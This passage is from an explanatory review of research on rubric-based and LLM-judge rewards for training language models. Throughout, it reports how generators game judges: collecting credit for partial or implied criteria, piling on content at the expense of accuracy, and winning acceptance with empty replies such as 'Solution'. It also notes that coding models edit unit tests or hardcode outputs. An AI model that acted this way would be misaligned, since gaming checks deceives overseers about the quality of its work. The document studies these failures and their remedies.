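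"Rubrics as Rewards" trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, training with rubrics improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

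A smaller experiment separates the sources of the gain. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, and the judge gave a single rating in every case.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
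| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics written without a reference answer did no better than showing the judge one, though the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and turning that answer into a checklist adds a few more points. In another test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a generator will make.

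GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a generator that had learned to exploit it during training would have scored well in the evaluation too. The GPQA result is more reliable because those questions have known answers, but the gain there was smaller.

Rubrics can also supplement a programmed check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

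### How generators game a rubric

A generator can exploit a judge that applies the rubric wrongly, or a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

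Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Some of these false credits would appear even without exploitation, because each new response gives the judge another chance to make mistakes. The rise during training is stronger evidence of exploitation, as are the HealthBench results. The generator trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

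The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35% it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

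Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They have the generator write ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those responses would be without the rubric. The average difference per token estimates a KL divergence, which shrinks as the generator learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the estimate was lowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

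This signal can't show what the rubric leaves out. In medicine, when the panel used the rubric, it favored the generator trained with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the responses without a rubric, they favored the original on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

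This is likely because the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Criteria that require a response to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require it to be accurate or avoid something carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. All four criteria in the bicarbonate example reward content, so a false sentence about something else would not lower either answer's score.

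The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and no people compared whole responses. Retraining with reweighted criteria would be a better test. If the explanation is right, it also weakens the HealthBench results of Gunjal and colleagues, because about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics goes to criteria that reward content.

Several teams are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training, which seems better suited to missing criteria, since random omission cannot add them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to test how well such hacking can be detected, since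 they can then identify when a generator starts to exploit those biases.

### Judges that accept almost nothing

Some judges approve responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was supposed to judge each response against a known answer. The generator's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

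The team then gave various judges ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to questions from five datasets. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and how accurately it judged ordinary answers on the VerifyBench test.

| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
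| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how often it accepted the empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen accepted empty responses more than four times as often. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the judges available now.

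Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself, matching its own solution to the known answer, and accepting the response without properly checking it. On a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

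The team's remedy was a model called Master-RM. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these sentences and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data.

Another team had trained Multi-sub RM from the same Qwen model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, so comparing the two models shows how much the truncated solutions contributed. The ordinary examples alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remainder, which matters because a generator needs only one phrase that works. But the test used only ten fixed phrases. A search for similar phrases found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of GSM8K questions, and a generator in training would search far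 more widely.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found a less obvious failure when they compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks of human preferences. They used each judge to train a separate copy of the same generator, Qwen3-8B, with identical settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the generator's average score on outside tests collapsed with RRM-32B as the judge, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

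They argue that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the first because of its bullet points is correct, but a generator trained on such verdicts could learn to produce bullet points instead of sympathy.

To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, drawing on human comments where a benchmark had them. Gemini then checked whether each judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

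The remedy, R-Align, trains a judge with reinforcement learning and rewards it only when its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference. A comparison judge was rewarded for the verdict alone. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training with each judge. A program can check the answers in the first group of tests (mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions), and language models grade the responses in the second.

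| Judge | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons (HelpSteer3) | Generator, five checkable tests | Generator, three graded tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 44.6% | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 34.6% | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
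| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 46.9% | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 29.2% | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align gave the best overall result at both sizes, as the diagnosis predicts. The other results fit the diagnosis less well. Rewarding the 14-billion-parameter judge for verdicts alone made its reasons worse, yet the generator trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with the original judge. The generator improved only on tests that language models grade, and training with any of the judges made it slightly worse on the checkable tests.

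Lai and colleagues report that how often a judge reached the right verdict for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the generator's final score, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B, the judge whose failure prompted the study. The gap is much smaller in the published scores for the six judges in the table, which give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for right verdicts with right reasons and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy.

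R-Align judges also learned from a stronger model's explanations, which could have improved them in other ways. The 14-billion-parameter version, for example, was 92.0% accurate on RewardBench 2, against 88.1% for its verdict-only counterpart. A judge's written reasons may also not be what produced its verdict. A more direct test of the diagnosis would be to remove the bullet points from the sympathetic response and see whether RRM-32B still chose it.

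### Compared with a programmed check

Gunjal and colleagues describe a verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check. With no judge, persuasive wording or an opening like "Solution" earns no reward, and with only one criterion, a good explanation can't outweigh a wrong answer. But a program can be too rigid. On VerifyBench, which also includes answers in words, a rule-based mathematics checker was right only 67% of the time, while the best judges reached about 95%. Wang and colleagues note that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning. Coding models have also cheated by editing the unit tests or writing the expected outputs into their programs. Such cheating can be hard to spot afterwards. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested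 whether language models could find it in 517 synthetic coding transcripts, about half of them honest. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a detection score (F1) of 45% when shown one transcript at a time and 63% when shown several to compare.
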